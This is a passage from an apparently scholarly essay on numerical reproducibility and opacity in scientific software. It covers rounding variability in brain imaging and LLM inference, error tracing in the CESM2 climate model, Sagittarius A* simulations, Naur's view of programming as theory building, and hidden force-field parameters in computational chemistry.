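where *e* is the exponent of *x*, ξ is a random number between −½ and ½, and *t* is the number of bits to preserve. With *t* = 53 for double precision or 24 for single precision, the error affects only about the last bit. If the outputs have mean μ and standard deviation σ, the number of significant bits is

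*s* = −log₂ |σ/μ|.

For example, if repeated runs give an average cortical thickness of 2.5 millimetres with a standard deviation of 0.01, then *s* is about 8 bits, or 2.4 decimal digits. The computer may print fifteen digits, but the digits beyond those depend on how it rounded.

Random errors are useful only if they have roughly the same effect as actually changing computers. Salari and colleagues tested this on scans of 20 people from the Human Connectome Project, a public collection of brain data. They processed each scan on three versions of Linux, and then three times on one version with random errors in the mathematical library. The two methods lost similar amounts of precision in similar parts of the brain. Both left an average of 7.76 significant bits out of 24, or little more than two decimal digits.

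Three runs per person give only a rough estimate of the spread. The researchers also chose *t* to match the real differences as closely as possible, which could have made the agreement look better than it was. But almost any value from 21 to 53 worked about as well, so the choice probably mattered little.

Differences between runs of the same person's scan were about 13 times smaller than differences between people, so rounding would not cause one person's brain to be confused with another's. But medical studies often look for differences between groups that are much smaller than those between individuals, and a rounding effect of this size could affect their results.

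### Stable results can still be wrong

In *Numerical Uncertainty in Linear Registration*, Mirhakimi, Chatelain and colleagues (2025) applied random rounding to linear registration, a common step in brain imaging in which software moves, rotates, stretches and skews a scan until it lines up with a standard template. They tested three widely used tools (SPM, FSL and ANTs) on scans of 50 people with Parkinson's disease and 50 healthy people. Each tool aligned each scan once normally and ten times with random rounding errors.

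For each run, they summarized the movement of the scan as a distance in millimetres,

*D* = ‖*t*‖ + 50 × (π/180) × ‖*r*‖,

where *t* is the shift in millimetres, *r* is the rotation in degrees, and 50 millimetres is roughly the radius of an adult brain. A one-degree rotation therefore counts as about 0.87 millimetres. The standard deviation of *D* over the ten runs measured the numerical uncertainty. It may understate the problem, because *D* ignores direction. A run that shifts the brain a millimetre to the left has the same *D* as one that shifts it a millimetre to the right.

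With the tools' default settings, the median uncertainty was 0.05 millimetres for FSL, 0.07 millimetres for ANTs, and less than two billionths of a millimetre for SPM. For some scans, the uncertainty with FSL and ANTs exceeded 0.2 millimetres, and in several cases it exceeded one millimetre. Researchers usually consider a head movement of 0.2 millimetres in the scanner substantial. Random errors also caused ANTs to fail completely in some runs on scans from four people, though it had aligned those scans successfully without the errors.

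The likely reason is how the tools search for the best alignment. FSL and ANTs begin with a coarse version of the image and refine the match in stages. A tiny difference at an early stage can lead the search to a different solution, which the later stages do not correct. SPM also penalizes alignments that are unlikely given how human heads usually vary in size and shape. Mirhakimi and colleagues at first suspected that the random errors they added had not reached SPM's calculations, but a second tool for adding errors gave similar results.

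SPM was stable but not the most accurate tool. The researchers inspected the normal alignments by eye and rejected 15 or 26 of SPM's 100, depending on the template. With default settings, they rejected five or six of FSL's and two of ANTs's. A program can produce the same bad alignment every time, so a scientist who chose software by numerical stability alone might pick a less accurate program.

Within each tool, though, the failed alignments tended to vary more than the successful ones. A scientist could therefore treat large variation as a reason to check a scan again. The evidence is preliminary, since most combinations of tool and settings had only two to seven failures to detect.

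Patients' scans were no less stable than those of healthy people, but rounding could still change the conclusion of a medical study, because the same amount of noise in both groups can blur the difference between them. Chatelain, Sokolowski and colleagues (2026) examined this problem for Parkinson's disease in *The practical impact of numerical variability on structural MRI measures*. They modified FreeSurfer to simulate differences between computers, and introduced a Numerical-Population Variability Ratio to assess how rounding could affect reported group differences and links to clinical measures.

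In its simplest form, a ratio of this kind is

σ_num / σ_pop,

where σ_num is the standard deviation over repeated runs of one person's scan and σ_pop is the standard deviation between people. Suppose the ratio is 0.2 for the thickness of some brain region, and a study finds that the average thickness in patients and healthy people differs by 2.1 standard errors. By the usual convention, a difference above 1.96 is statistically significant. If rounding affects each person's scan independently, repeating the analysis on other computers would move the result up and down with a standard deviation of 0.2 standard errors. The difference would lose its significance in about a quarter of the repetitions. A difference of 4 standard errors would practically never lose it.

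### When is a ported program still the same?

Climate modellers often have to port a model, or adapt it to run on a new supercomputer or with a new compiler. They cannot require the new output to match the old bit for bit, because differences in rounding alone will change the simulated weather. But a mistake in the port would also change the weather, and modellers cannot tell the two causes apart by comparing one old run with one new run.

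Ensemble consistency testing compares the new run with a whole set of old ones:

1. On the old computer, the modellers run the model many times. Each time, they change the starting temperatures by an amount close to the rounding error.
2. From each run they calculate averages, such as the mean temperature, rainfall and cloud cover of the whole planet over a year.
3. They work out how much these averages vary from run to run, and how they vary together. A warm year might normally be a humid one, for example, so a warm and dry year could be suspicious even if neither value is unusual on its own.
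4. They run the model on the new computer and check whether its averages fit the pattern.

If the new run fits the ensemble, the modellers treat the ported model as the same model for scientific purposes. The test can't show that the model is correct, because any error in the original version will be in the ensemble too. A failure shows that the results differ by more than rounding can explain, but the modellers still have to find the cause.

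Chatelain, Tetrel and colleagues (2023), in *A numerical variability approach to results stability tests*, developed a similar test for fMRIPrep, a program that prepares brain scans for analysis. Its developers had promised stable results over several years and needed to know whether an update had broken that promise. For each of eight people, the researchers ran the program 30 times with random rounding. At each point in the image, they calculated the mean brightness μ and the standard deviation σ. For an updated version that gives brightness *x* at that point, the test calculates

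*z* = (*x* − μ)/σ,

and rejects the new image if *z* is too far from zero at any point. An image has about a million points, and some will be unusual by chance, so the threshold has to be strict. To keep the risk of a false alarm for the whole image below 5%, *z* must be more than about 5.5 standard deviations from zero at some point.

The test detected subtle updates to the image processing and accepted variations that came only from rounding. But thirty runs are too few to show how often a result 5.5 standard deviations from the mean occurs, so the threshold relies on the assumption that brightness is normally distributed even far from the mean.

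Tests of this kind are also most lenient where a program is least stable. If rounding already makes results for one region of the brain vary widely, an update can change them considerably and still pass. This was a concern in fMRIPrep, where an average of 2.5 to 8.5 of the 12 available bits were significant, depending on the person and the settings. Making a program more stable therefore also makes its errors easier to detect.

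### Neural networks and language models

Trained neural networks can be less sensitive to rounding than conventional software, even though they consist mostly of multiplications and additions, each of which can introduce a rounding error. *Numerical Uncertainty of Convolutional Neural Networks Inference for Structural Brain MRI Analysis* (Gonzalez Pepe, Sivakolunthu and colleagues, 2023) reported this for two networks. One of them, FastSurfer, which divides a brain scan into regions, had an average Dice coefficient (a measure of overlap, where 1 means identical) of 0.99 under random rounding, compared with 0.92 for the conventional program FreeSurfer. If anything, the comparison favoured FreeSurfer, because random errors affected only its mathematical library but affected every operation in the networks. The researchers attributed the difference to the fact that FreeSurfer searches for the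 best solution anew for each scan, whereas a trained network applies a fixed sequence of simple operations.

Training a network involves a search, so Gonzalez-Pepe, Chatelain and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertain but Useful*, trained FastSurfer repeatedly with either random rounding or different random starting values. The resulting networks performed about equally well but drew different boundaries. Their results varied more than FreeSurfer's in every region of the cortex and in 6 of 19 deeper regions, and less in three of the deeper regions. The rounding results are provisional because they cover only one of FastSurfer's three component networks at an early stage of training. Still, they suggest that a stable trained network may be one of many that the same procedure could have produced.

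Large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots, can give different answers to the same question even after training. They produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and usually choose each token partly at random. A user can turn off this randomness by setting a parameter called temperature to zero, so that the program always picks the token with the highest score, but the answers can still vary.

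*The Token Not Taken* (2026) recounts that in 2025 Horace He and colleagues at the company Thinking Machines Lab argued that results differ mainly because the number of requests a server processes together varies. Many people had blamed parallel processors for adding numbers in an unpredictable order, but the individual calculations can give exactly the same result every time if the input has the same shape. A server saves time by processing requests from several users in a batch, and the size of the batch depends on how many people are using the service. When the batch size changes, the software may divide up its sums differently, which changes the rounding.

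A rounding difference usually does not change which token scores highest. But if the top two tokens have almost equal scores, it can reverse their order, and the program then picks a different token. Because each token depends on those before it, the rest of the answer can change completely. A scientist who uses a language model to sort thousands of abstracts may therefore get a few different classifications the next day, and nothing in her data or settings would explain why. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) notes that OpenAI warns users about such differences and provides a "system fingerprint" to help them track changes.

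Engineers can prevent this kind of variation. Thinking Machines Lab rewrote three basic operations so that they add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), the language model Qwen3-8B then gave identical output in 1,000 runs, although it processed requests more slowly. Another project, LLM-42, is designed to reduce this slowdown by enforcing identical results only for the requests that need them.

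## Why is it hard to trace a simulation's errors to one of its parts?

A simulation can have correct code, give the same result on every computer and still be wrong about the world. Finding which part is responsible is hard in a climate model because the parts affect one another throughout the run and modellers have adjusted them to work together. Some philosophers think it may be impossible to trace these errors to a single part.

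### How a climate model is built

Climate modellers start with equations from physics that describe how air and water move and carry heat. Nobody can solve these equations exactly, so modellers divide the atmosphere and the ocean into a grid of boxes. The program calculates the wind, temperature and humidity in each box, then repeats the calculation for a short time later. In the standard version of CESM2, a leading American model, an atmospheric box is about 100 kilometres from north to south and, at the equator, about 140 kilometres from east to west.

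Most clouds are much smaller than that. Modellers therefore use a parameterization, a simplified formula that stands in for a process too small or too complex to simulate directly. One simple parameterization calculates the fraction *C* of a box that clouds cover from its relative humidity *H*:

*C* = 1 − √((1 − *H*)/(1 − *H*₀)),

where *H*₀ is the humidity at which clouds begin to form. At 95% humidity, the formula gives 50% cloud cover if *H*₀ is 80%, but only 29% if *H*₀ is 90%. Nobody can simply measure *H*₀ in the sky, because it describes an average over a box whose size the modellers chose.

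Modellers set uncertain parameters by tuning, which means adjusting them until the model's output matches chosen observations. One common target is the energy balance at the top of the atmosphere. If the simulated planet absorbs more energy than it gives off, it will warm even when nothing is disturbing the climate. When modellers moved CESM2 to a coarser grid, they had to restore this balance, partly by lowering from 500 to 200 micrometres the size at which ice crystals in a cloud count as snow. The new value therefore partly reflects the grid, not just the behaviour of real ice crystals.

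Modellers group the parameterizations into modules for the atmosphere, ocean, land and sea ice. They then couple the modules so that they exchange heat and water while the simulation runs.

### The argument for holism

In *Holism, entrenchment, and the future of climate model pluralism*, Lenhard and Winsberg (2010) argue that explaining a climate model's performance part by part is extremely difficult or even impossible. They say that modellers lack "analytic understanding", or knowledge of how much each part contributes to the model's successes and failures.

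Errors are hard to trace partly because the modules interact at every step. Suppose a cloud formula produces too little cloud over the tropical ocean. More sunlight reaches the water, which warms and evaporates faster. The air becomes more humid, and the formula then produces more cloud. After a few simulated years, the cloud cover may look about right while the ocean is too warm, and a modeller might blame the ocean module. Lenhard and Winsberg call this "fuzzy" modularity, because the model has parts that nobody can deal with separately.

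The other reason is the model's history. Modellers test a new parameterization inside the model they already have, so they judge it by how well it works with the existing parts and their errors. They also add kludges, or local fixes. Other parts may come to depend on a kludge, so that removing it would make them worse. Lenhard and Winsberg call this "generative entrenchment", a term they take from the philosopher William Wimsatt.

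Lenhard's *Holism, or the Erosion of Modularity* (2018) argues that modellers cannot entirely avoid parameterization, tuning and kludging, and that all three erode modularity. A parameterization usually contains values that modellers must choose. They tune these values according to how the whole model behaves, so a value may compensate for an error elsewhere in the model. A kludge may work only in the model it was written for.

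Errors become harder to trace as a model is developed. In Gramelsberger, Lenhard and Parker's *Philosophical Perspectives on Earth System Modeling*, Lenhard describes how modellers repeatedly compare the simulated climate with known data and adjust the model. Choices in one part come to depend on earlier choices in another, and it becomes harder to tell which assumption led to which result. Lenhard and Winsberg therefore expect climate models to keep producing different forecasts.

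### Errors that cancel out

Tuning a whole model can hide errors because two of them may cancel out. A very simple model of global warming shows how:

Δ*T* = *S* × *F*.

The forcing *F* is the change people have caused in the Earth's energy balance, in watts per square metre. *S* is the model's sensitivity, the warming for each watt of forcing. The formula leaves out the time the oceans take to warm.

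Suppose the observed warming Δ*T* is 1.0 °C. Model A has a sensitivity of 0.5 and a forcing of 2.0, which gives 1.0 °C. Model B has a sensitivity of 0.8 and a forcing of 1.25, which also gives 1.0 °C. If the true forcing is 2.0, both of model B's values are wrong, and the errors cancel. A developer who corrects only the forcing will get 0.8 × 2.0 = 1.6 °C. She has improved the model, but it now fits the observations worse, so she might reasonably undo the correction.

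An error in the forcing could come from aerosols, tiny particles in the air that reflect sunlight and make clouds brighter. Suppose greenhouse gases contribute 3.0 watts in both models, while aerosols take away 1.0 in model A and 1.75 in model B. If greenhouse forcing later rises to 5.0 and the aerosols disappear, model A gives 2.5 °C of warming and model B gives 4.0 °C, even though both give the same warming for the past.

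Modellers need a climate without industrial aerosols to tell models A and B apart. If the forcing in an ice age was −8 watts compared with the climate before industrialization, model A gives 4.0 °C of cooling and model B gives 6.4 °C. Evidence from the ice age could then show which model's sensitivity is more accurate.

### Models that ran hot

Equilibrium climate sensitivity is the warming that would follow a doubling of carbon dioxide once the climate had settled. For decades, model estimates had ranged from 1.5 to 4.5 °C, according to Snider (2019) in *NCAR's new climate model is running hot*. NCAR, the National Center for Atmospheric Research in Colorado, had just released CESM2, whose sensitivity was about 5.3 °C, up from about 4.1 °C in the previous version. *High Equilibrium and Transient Climate Sensitivity in the Community Earth System Model* notes that several other major modelling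 centres also reported higher sensitivities in their models of that generation.

CESM2 nevertheless reproduced the warming of the twentieth century well, and it matched many observations better than its predecessor did. Past warming is a weak test of equilibrium sensitivity, partly because the oceans warm slowly. *Characteristics of future warmer base states in CESM2* (Meehl, Arblaster and colleagues, 2020) reports that the old and new versions had about the same transient response, the warming when gradually rising carbon dioxide has doubled. The two versions' projections diverged only around 2050.

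*High Climate Sensitivity in the Community Earth System Model Version 2* (Gettelman, Hannay and colleagues, 2019) attributed the increase in the model's climate sensitivity to cloud feedbacks, changes in clouds that strengthen or weaken warming. Part of the increase could have come from an improvement to the model. Many clouds over the Southern Ocean contain water that stays liquid below freezing, and older models had too little of this liquid and too much ice. When icy clouds warm, droplets replace some of the ice and reflect more sunlight, which slows the warming. This effect is weaker in a model that starts with less ice. The modellers therefore could not tell from the high sensitivity alone whether CESM2 had removed an old error or gained a new one.

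### Tracing an error in CESM2

In 2022, modellers at NCAR and several universities reported using the last ice age to test the climate model CESM2. Chemical traces in ocean sediments suggest that the planet was 5.6 °C colder about 21,000 years ago than just before industrialization, with a 95% range of 4.4 to 6.8 °C. The modellers ran CESM2 on a coarser grid to save computing time. After 100 simulated years, the simulated planet was 9.0 °C colder than just before industrialization and still cooling.

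The researchers then put older cloud parameterizations back into the model one at a time. These covered ice nucleation (how ice crystals begin to form), cloud microphysics (how droplets and crystals grow, melt and fall) and turbulence. They also tried two changes to the new microphysics code. For each version, they simulated the ice age and, in a separate experiment, doubled the carbon dioxide.

| Version of the model | Ice-age cooling after 100 years (°C) | Equilibrium sensitivity (°C) |
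|---|---|---|
| CESM2 on the coarser grid | 9.0 | 6.1 |
| All cloud parameterizations old | 6.3 | 3.7 |
| Only ice nucleation old | 5.9 | 3.8 |
| Only microphysics old | 6.3 | 4.3 |
| Only turbulence old | 8.9 | 6.2 |
| New, without the limit on ice crystals | 6.9 | 5.0 |
| New, with shorter time steps | 8.2 | 4.8 |
| New, with both changes | 6.4 | 4.0 |

Turbulence made almost no difference, whereas ice nucleation and microphysics made a large one. The modellers could have gone back to the old versions of these two, but the new versions had better support from theory and observation, so they looked for an error in the new code instead.

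Researchers found one such error in an upper limit on the number of ice crystals in a cloud. The program calculated this limit by adding up the sources of crystals. When modellers replaced the ice-nucleation scheme, nobody added the new source to the sum. The new scheme could then add ice to a cloud without adding crystals, so the crystals became too large and fell out too quickly. Modellers had introduced the limit to stop an older scheme, with time steps of 30 minutes, from producing far too many crystals. It stayed in the program after both the scheme and the long time steps had gone, much as one would expect from Lenhard and Winsberg's account of kludges.

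Removing the limit brought the ice-age cooling down to 6.9 °C, but the model now had about ten times as many ice crystals as observers have found in clouds at northern mid-latitudes. The limit had masked a second problem, the length of the time step. CESM2 calculated the microphysics every 600 seconds, which can be too long for a process that slows down as it goes on. Suppose crystals disappear at a rate that would remove all of them in 600 seconds if it stayed constant, but the rate falls in proportion to the number remaining. A single 600-second step applies the starting rate throughout and leaves no crystals, when 37% should remain. Eight 75-second steps leave 34%.

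In the climate model CESM2, the long time step produced too many ice crystals. Splitting each step into four reduced the number in some high clouds from about 900 per litre to about 100. The results hardly changed beyond eight to sixteen steps.

The modellers made both changes, retuned the model slightly, and ran the new version for 500 simulated years. The ice-age cooling was 6.7 °C and would eventually have reached about 7.3 °C, slightly more than the evidence suggests. The sensitivity fell to 3.9 °C, and the effect of aerosols on clouds weakened by about 20%. The new version still reproduced twentieth-century warming well, as one would expect if errors in sensitivity and aerosol cooling had partly cancelled out in the original.

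The number of ice crystals accounted for less than half of the effect that shorter time steps had on cloud feedback, and the modellers did not know exactly what caused the rest. The ice-age test also depended on other parts of the model. When the modellers let vegetation respond to the cold, the simulated planet cooled by more than another degree. They left this response out because they did not know how realistic it was, so their conclusion about the clouds depended partly on that choice.

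### Are climate models impenetrable or only slow to diagnose?

Modellers can diagnose errors and regularly do, as O'Loughlin argues in *Diagnosing errors in climate model intercomparisons*. He points out that Lenhard and Winsberg's argument is about individual models, but their evidence comes from projects that compare many models. In one of these, which began in 1989, 31 groups ran their atmosphere models with the same observed sea temperatures. According to a review about a decade later, some errors remained unexplained.

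O'Loughlin suggests that the comparison itself may have been the obstacle. The 31 models were built independently and differed in many ways at once, so comparing them could not follow the "first law of climate modeling" that the climate scientist Stephen Schneider proposed in 1979. Under that law, modellers who want to understand cause and effect should change no more than one thing at a time. Much of what each group knew about its own tuning also stayed within the group.

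Even so, some of the participants found causes. In 1995, Peter Gleckler and colleagues used the results of 15 models to calculate how much heat the oceans would have to carry. In some models, heat moved north across much of the Southern Hemisphere, which is the wrong direction. The researchers suspected the clouds, so they replaced the simulated effect of clouds on radiation with the observed one and repeated the calculation. The heat then moved in the right direction. This is good evidence that the simulated clouds were at fault, but it does not identify the faulty formula in any particular model.

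A plausible guess about the source of an error can also be wrong. In 1997, Sengupta and Boyle studied four models that had all started from the same code. Three of them used the same formula for convective clouds, which form in rising air, but did not have similar errors. Differences in how the models treated land and radiation seemed to matter more.

The CESM2 modellers had an easier task, because they worked with one model and could change one thing at a time. Lenhard and Winsberg could still object that swapping a part shows only how it behaves in combination with the others, not how much of the error the part itself causes. O'Loughlin considers this objection and answers that people could use it to dismiss any diagnosis, so there would be no point in looking at evidence.

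The CESM2 results give the reply some support. Restoring the old ice nucleation alone lowers the sensitivity by 2.3 °C, restoring the old microphysics alone lowers it by 1.8 °C, and restoring the old turbulence scheme alone raises it by 0.1 °C. These effects add up to a reduction of 4.0 °C, but replacing all the cloud parameterizations together lowers the sensitivity by only 2.4 °C, so there is no single correct way to divide the 2.4 °C among the parts. The modellers also could not change the turbulence scheme without adjusting something else. In the carbon dioxide experiment, they had to raise a humidity threshold for low clouds, similar to *H*₀ above, from 95% to 99% to stop the simulated climate from drifting into a cold state.

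Other effects are easier to separate. Removing the limit on ice crystals lowers the sensitivity by 1.1 °C, and shortening the time steps lowers it by 1.3 °C. Making both changes together lowers it by 2.1 °C, fairly close to the 2.4 °C sum of the separate effects.

Modellers therefore cannot always say how much each part contributes to an error, as holism claims, but they can often find and correct a mistake without knowing that. Lenhard and Winsberg call tracing errors to their source both "impossible" and "extremely difficult". The first is too strong, but the second is about right. NCAR released CESM2 in 2018, and the explanation in terms of the crystal limit and time steps came four years later. Before then, scientists at NCAR had run the model nearly 300 times to find out why new emissions data made its surface temperatures too high. The runs behind the table above total almost 2,900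 simulated years.

Lenhard's later view is closer to O'Loughlin's than the original dispute suggests. In his part of the paper by Gramelsberger and colleagues, he grants that modellers gain a "pragmatic" understanding from working with a model. They develop a feel for which adjustments will produce which behaviour, as technicians do with their machines. Such knowledge is hard to pass on, so O'Loughlin proposes that modellers compile a list of past errors, with the cause of each and how it was found. He also wants them to predict errors before looking at a model's output. He admits that this would take resources, and that a list based on a few models might not help with others.

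### Gas around the black hole Sagittarius A*

The CESM2 modellers had an older version of the model that simulated the ice age fairly well, and they could swap parts between it and CESM2. But astrophysicists who simulate the gas around Sagittarius A* have no version that matches all their observations.

The observations include data from the Event Horizon Telescope, a network of radio telescopes around the world that observed Sagittarius A* in 2017. The simulations calculate how hot, magnetized gas moves in the black hole's gravity and how much radiation it gives off. In 2022, the telescope's research collaboration compared them with 11 observational constraints, which Doboszewski and Elder describe:

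- Five come from the telescope's own data and concern the size and shape of the source, including the ring in its image.
- Four come from other observations, such as the source's size and brightness at a lower radio frequency.
- Two concern variability, or how much the source's brightness and the signal that the telescopes record change over time.

None of the standard simulations satisfied all 11 constraints. The main problem was variability, as nearly all of them failed to match the observed changes in brightness. Two satisfied the nine constraints that did not concern variability. Many simulations with strong magnetic fields would have been consistent with the data if their variability had been about 30% lower.

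The researchers also changed some of the standard assumptions. In some simulations, winds from nearby stars supplied the gas, and in others the disc of gas was tilted relative to the black hole's spin. Six of these simulations satisfied every constraint at first, but each failed at least one when the researchers ran them for longer.

Doboszewski and Elder argue that these simulations are opaque because the researchers cannot tell what is causing them to fail tests. Failing a test would not be enough to make them opaque, since a model can be easy to understand and still be wrong. The simulations may leave out some physics, such as the cooling of electrons or a large, slowly changing region of gas that the telescope cannot detect. They may also contain numerical errors, or one of the constraints may be wrong. The researchers also use the simulations to infer the physical properties of Sagittarius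 A* and use those properties to judge the simulations, so they have to test both at once.

Opacity in Winsberg's sense need not be permanent. CESM2 was opaque in the same way until its modellers found the limit on ice crystals. The collaboration also has specific suspected causes that it can investigate one at a time. It has had more success with M87*, a black hole in another galaxy, where a clear class of simulations reproduces the observed properties. But researchers cannot check how the gas around Sagittarius A* behaved under very different conditions, as climate modellers can with an ice age, so they have fewer ways to separate errors that cancel out.

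The uncertainty affects what the researchers can infer about the black hole Sagittarius A*, such as its mass, from the image of the ring around it. It does not affect the image, because they produced it without these simulations.

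## How do developers lose their understanding of their own code?

Developers can lose their understanding of a program even while they still have all of its source code. The loss is most obvious when the program's designers leave, because they take knowledge that isn't in the code or the documentation.

### What the documents leave out

Naur (1985), in *Programming as Theory Building*, argued that the main product of programming is the programmers' knowledge of how the program deals with some part of the world, and that the code and documents are secondary. He called this knowledge a theory, a term he took from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. Someone who has a theory in Ryle's sense can do a task well and also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it.

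In Naur's view, a programmer who has the theory of a program can do several things that the documents alone would not enable her to do:

- She can say what each part of the program corresponds to in the world.
- She can say why each part is the way it is.
- She can see how best to change the program when someone needs it to do something new.

To change a program well, a programmer has to recognize how the new task resembles what the program already does. Naur held that nobody can write down rules for recognizing such similarities, any more than for recognizing a face, so better documentation would not solve the problem.

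One of his examples is a compiler that a team had written for one programming language. A new team wanted to extend it to a slightly larger language on a different computer. The new team had the annotated code, long written discussions of the design, and personal advice from the original programmers. Even so, in several major cases the new team proposed additions that made no use of facilities already built into the compiler, although the documentation covered them at length. The original programmers saw the problem instantly and suggested simple solutions within the existing design. Other programmers later took over the new compiler without their help. After about ten years the original structure was still visible, but a mass of unrelated additions had made it useless.

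Naur also describes a program of about 200,000 lines that monitored industrial production. The programmers who diagnosed its faults had worked on it full time since it was designed years earlier. They relied almost entirely on what they already knew and on the annotated code, and could not think of any further documentation that would help them. Programmers at the sites that used the system had full documentation and training, but they regularly ran into difficulties that the first group cleared up easily.

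In these anecdotes, some of them second-hand, complete documents were not enough for capable and motivated programmers. The anecdotes don't show how much a team could learn from better documents.

### When the team has gone

Naur called a program dead once the team that has its theory breaks up. A dead program can still run and give useful results. People notice that it is dead only when they need to change it and nobody knows how to do so sensibly. Naur thought it "strictly impossible" to recover a program's theory from its documentation alone, and advised new teams to discard the old code and solve the original problem afresh.

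The outdated limit on ice crystals in the climate model CESM2 fits this account fairly well. Modellers could read all the code, but anyone who did not know the limit's purpose could easily forget to update it. Years later, modellers worked out what the limit was for and why it was doing harm. People can therefore recover at least part of a lost theory, although they may need many experiments. Naur acknowledged that a new team might develop a theory that differs from the original.

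A scientific calculation can become unrecoverable within ten years. In *Digital Scientific Notations as a Human-Computer Interface in Computer-Aided Research*, Hinsen (2018) describes trying to repeat a published simulation of peptides, which are short chains of amino acids. He used a simulation program he had written himself. It gave very different structures, so he tried to find out what he had done differently. The original paper gave more detail than most in its field, and its author had published the software. But the exact version was no longer available, and the description of the parameters did not match the files in a later release. The author also wrote that "more sophisticated methods were used" in some cases, but did not describe them.

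Hinsen doubts that a complete archive of the software would have let him compare the two methods. He would have had to read code that programmers had rewritten for speed, and he considers such a comparison hopeless in practice.

### Is bad engineering to blame?

In *Epistemic Opacity, Confirmation Holism and Technical Debt*, Newman argues that simulations are opaque because their developers neglected good engineering. A shortcut creates technical debt when it leads to extra errors and maintenance later. Suppose a programmer in a hurry types the length of a time step into a formula as a plain number instead of referring to the setting that controls it. Anyone who later changes the time step has to know that the number is there, or the formula will be wrong.

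Newman denies that size alone makes software opaque. He argues that developers who divide a program into parts they can understand one at a time do not need to check every path through it. He therefore regards the kludges that Lenhard and Winsberg found in climate models as avoidable technical debt. He points out that two researchers who wanted diagrams of the overall design of eight climate models had to work the designs out from the code.

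Newman's best evidence is a study by Li and colleagues (2011) of a large commercial system that went through six releases in 17 years. A defect that spanned several components took more than 20 times as many changes to correct as a defect in one component. It was also six to eight times as likely to survive from one release to the next. This supports Newman's claim that the overall design of a program affects how easily people can correct it. But the study covers only one system, and it does not show that a better design would let modellers explain a simulation's results.

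Durán and Formanek (2018) reply in *Grounds for Trust* that good engineering itself creates opacity through information hiding, the practice of concealing details that a programmer does not need at the level where she is working. This differs from simplifying a scientific model. A physicist who ignores air resistance leaves it out of the calculation, whereas the computer still has to work out a cosine when a programmer uses a ready-made function and ignores how it does so. She cannot fully relate her program to what happens in the machine, and good practice discourages her from trying to.

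Sometimes a detail hidden inside a function affects a program's results. Glatard and colleagues' two brain-imaging runs diverged because of a one-bit difference in a cosine. The cosine function was separate from the rest of the program, as Newman would recommend, so the developers had little reason to look inside it.

Durán and Formanek are right that good design cannot remove all opacity, but a detail that programmers hide is not necessarily forgotten. Glatard's team could trace the difference to the cosine function because they could still examine the library. But the reason for an old kludge may exist only in the memory of someone who has retired. Durán and Formanek also accept that a person who knows how a simple adding circuit works can rely on its result without following it each time. By that standard, hiding a detail does not make a program opaque to someone who already understands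 that detail.

Dividing software cleanly into parts makes the code easier to read, but the parts can still affect one another when the program runs, as the clouds and the ocean do in a climate model. Newman therefore overstates his case when he writes that well-designed software "is not epistemically opaque".

### Inevitable and accidental opacity

Hinsen distinguishes inevitable from accidental opacity, which helps to settle how far each side is right. Some opacity is inevitable when a machine does the calculation. A scientist who calculates by hand sees every step. She sees less if she writes a program, less again if the program uses libraries, and very little if she asks a student to run a program that somebody else wrote. Accidental opacity comes from sources that scientists could eliminate, such as unrecorded assumptions, and Hinsen thinks they should.

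He divides scientific software into four layers. From bottom to top, they are general tools (such as compilers), libraries for standard mathematics, programs for a particular field (such as protein simulation), and scripts for a single project. The tools and libraries do well-defined jobs. A programmer can ignore how a sorting function works, because the word "sorted" covers almost everything she needs to know about the result. Nobody can describe a protein simulation so briefly. Researchers keep changing its scientific assumptions, and often the only complete statement of them is in the code.

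Information hiding is therefore mostly harmless in the two lower layers, apart from occasional surprises like the cosine function. In the upper two layers, it can hide scientific choices that other scientists need to judge. Newman's complaint applies best to those layers, where better engineering could make many of the choices visible.

### Parameters in computational chemistry

Computational chemists use software to calculate the structure and energy of molecules. In one common approach, molecular mechanics, a program treats a molecule as a set of balls joined by springs. It calculates the energy with a function called a force field,

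*U*(*X*, Φ, *G*),

where *X* is the positions of the atoms and Φ is a set of parameters. *G* is a graph that records which atoms are bonded and assigns each atom a type. A simple force field might include a term for each bond such as

*k*(*r* − *r*₀)²,

where *r* is the current length of the bond, *r*₀ its preferred length and *k* its stiffness. Chemists tune *k* and *r*₀ to match experiments or quantum calculations. They call this work parameterization, though climate modellers use the word differently.

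The tuning is laborious because a carbon atom with four neighbours behaves differently from one with three, so each needs its own type and parameters. With *n* types of atom, there are *n*(*n* + 1)/2 possible kinds of bond and (*n*⁴ + *n*²)/2 possible chains of four atoms, which need parameters for how they twist. Going from 10 types to 20 increases the possible bonds from 55 to 210 and the possible chains from 5,050 to 80,200. Many of these combinations never occur, but chemists could not find good values for all the rest. Programs would stop if a parameter was missing, so developers often filled the gap with a guess. Wieber and Hocquet (2018), in *Computational Chemistry as "Voodoo Quantum Mechanics"*, note that competing packages could fill the gaps in the same force field differently.

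Commercial licences made the parameters harder to check. Chemists had once sent their programs to an exchange that gave them away. *Only the initiates will have the secrets revealed* (Hocquet and Wieber, 2017) describes how American universities encouraged researchers to found companies in the 1980s, when drug manufacturers were a promising market for modelling software. Many programs became commercial packages, and some vendors supplied only executable files, without source code that a person could read.

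### The SAM1 dispute

In June 1993, these tensions led to a ten-day argument on the Computational Chemistry List, an email forum. Andy Holder, a chemist who also ran a software company, announced a paper with results from SAM1, a new semiempirical method. Semiempirical methods replace the slowest parts of a quantum calculation with tuned parameters. Holder said a fuller description of the model would follow. Graham Hurst, who worked for another software company, objected that the journal should not have accepted the paper, because nobody could reproduce the results without the description.

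Mark Thompson, who was writing his own modelling program, then described trying to rebuild an older method, MNDO, from published papers. He found misprints, inconsistent units, and parameters that MNDO's developers had taken from other methods without saying so. A French researcher, Evleth, had come across a paper that reported AM1 results for molecules containing sulphur, although AM1 officially had no sulphur parameters in that version of the program. He learned that the program had silently used MNDO's parameters for sulphur and that nobody had tested the combination.

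Thompson was an experienced developer, so lack of training does not explain his difficulty. According to Hurst, the creator of a well-known force field said that "the only complete specification is the program itself", though Wieber and Hocquet warn that the remark may be apocryphal.

Hurst thought authors should publish their science but could keep their code secret. Another chemist, Balducci, replied that in several cases the two could not be separated. For example, a program needs a definition of a ring of atoms, and that definition is part of both the science and the code.

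Douglas Smith, a university chemist, had only the executable files of a package whose source code companies could buy. He asked whether to put less trust in his own results, because he did not know exactly what method he was using, or in those of a company with the source code, because it could have altered the method without telling anyone. Some participants defended commercial software, saying that sales paid for its development and buyers could hold the vendor responsible if something went wrong.

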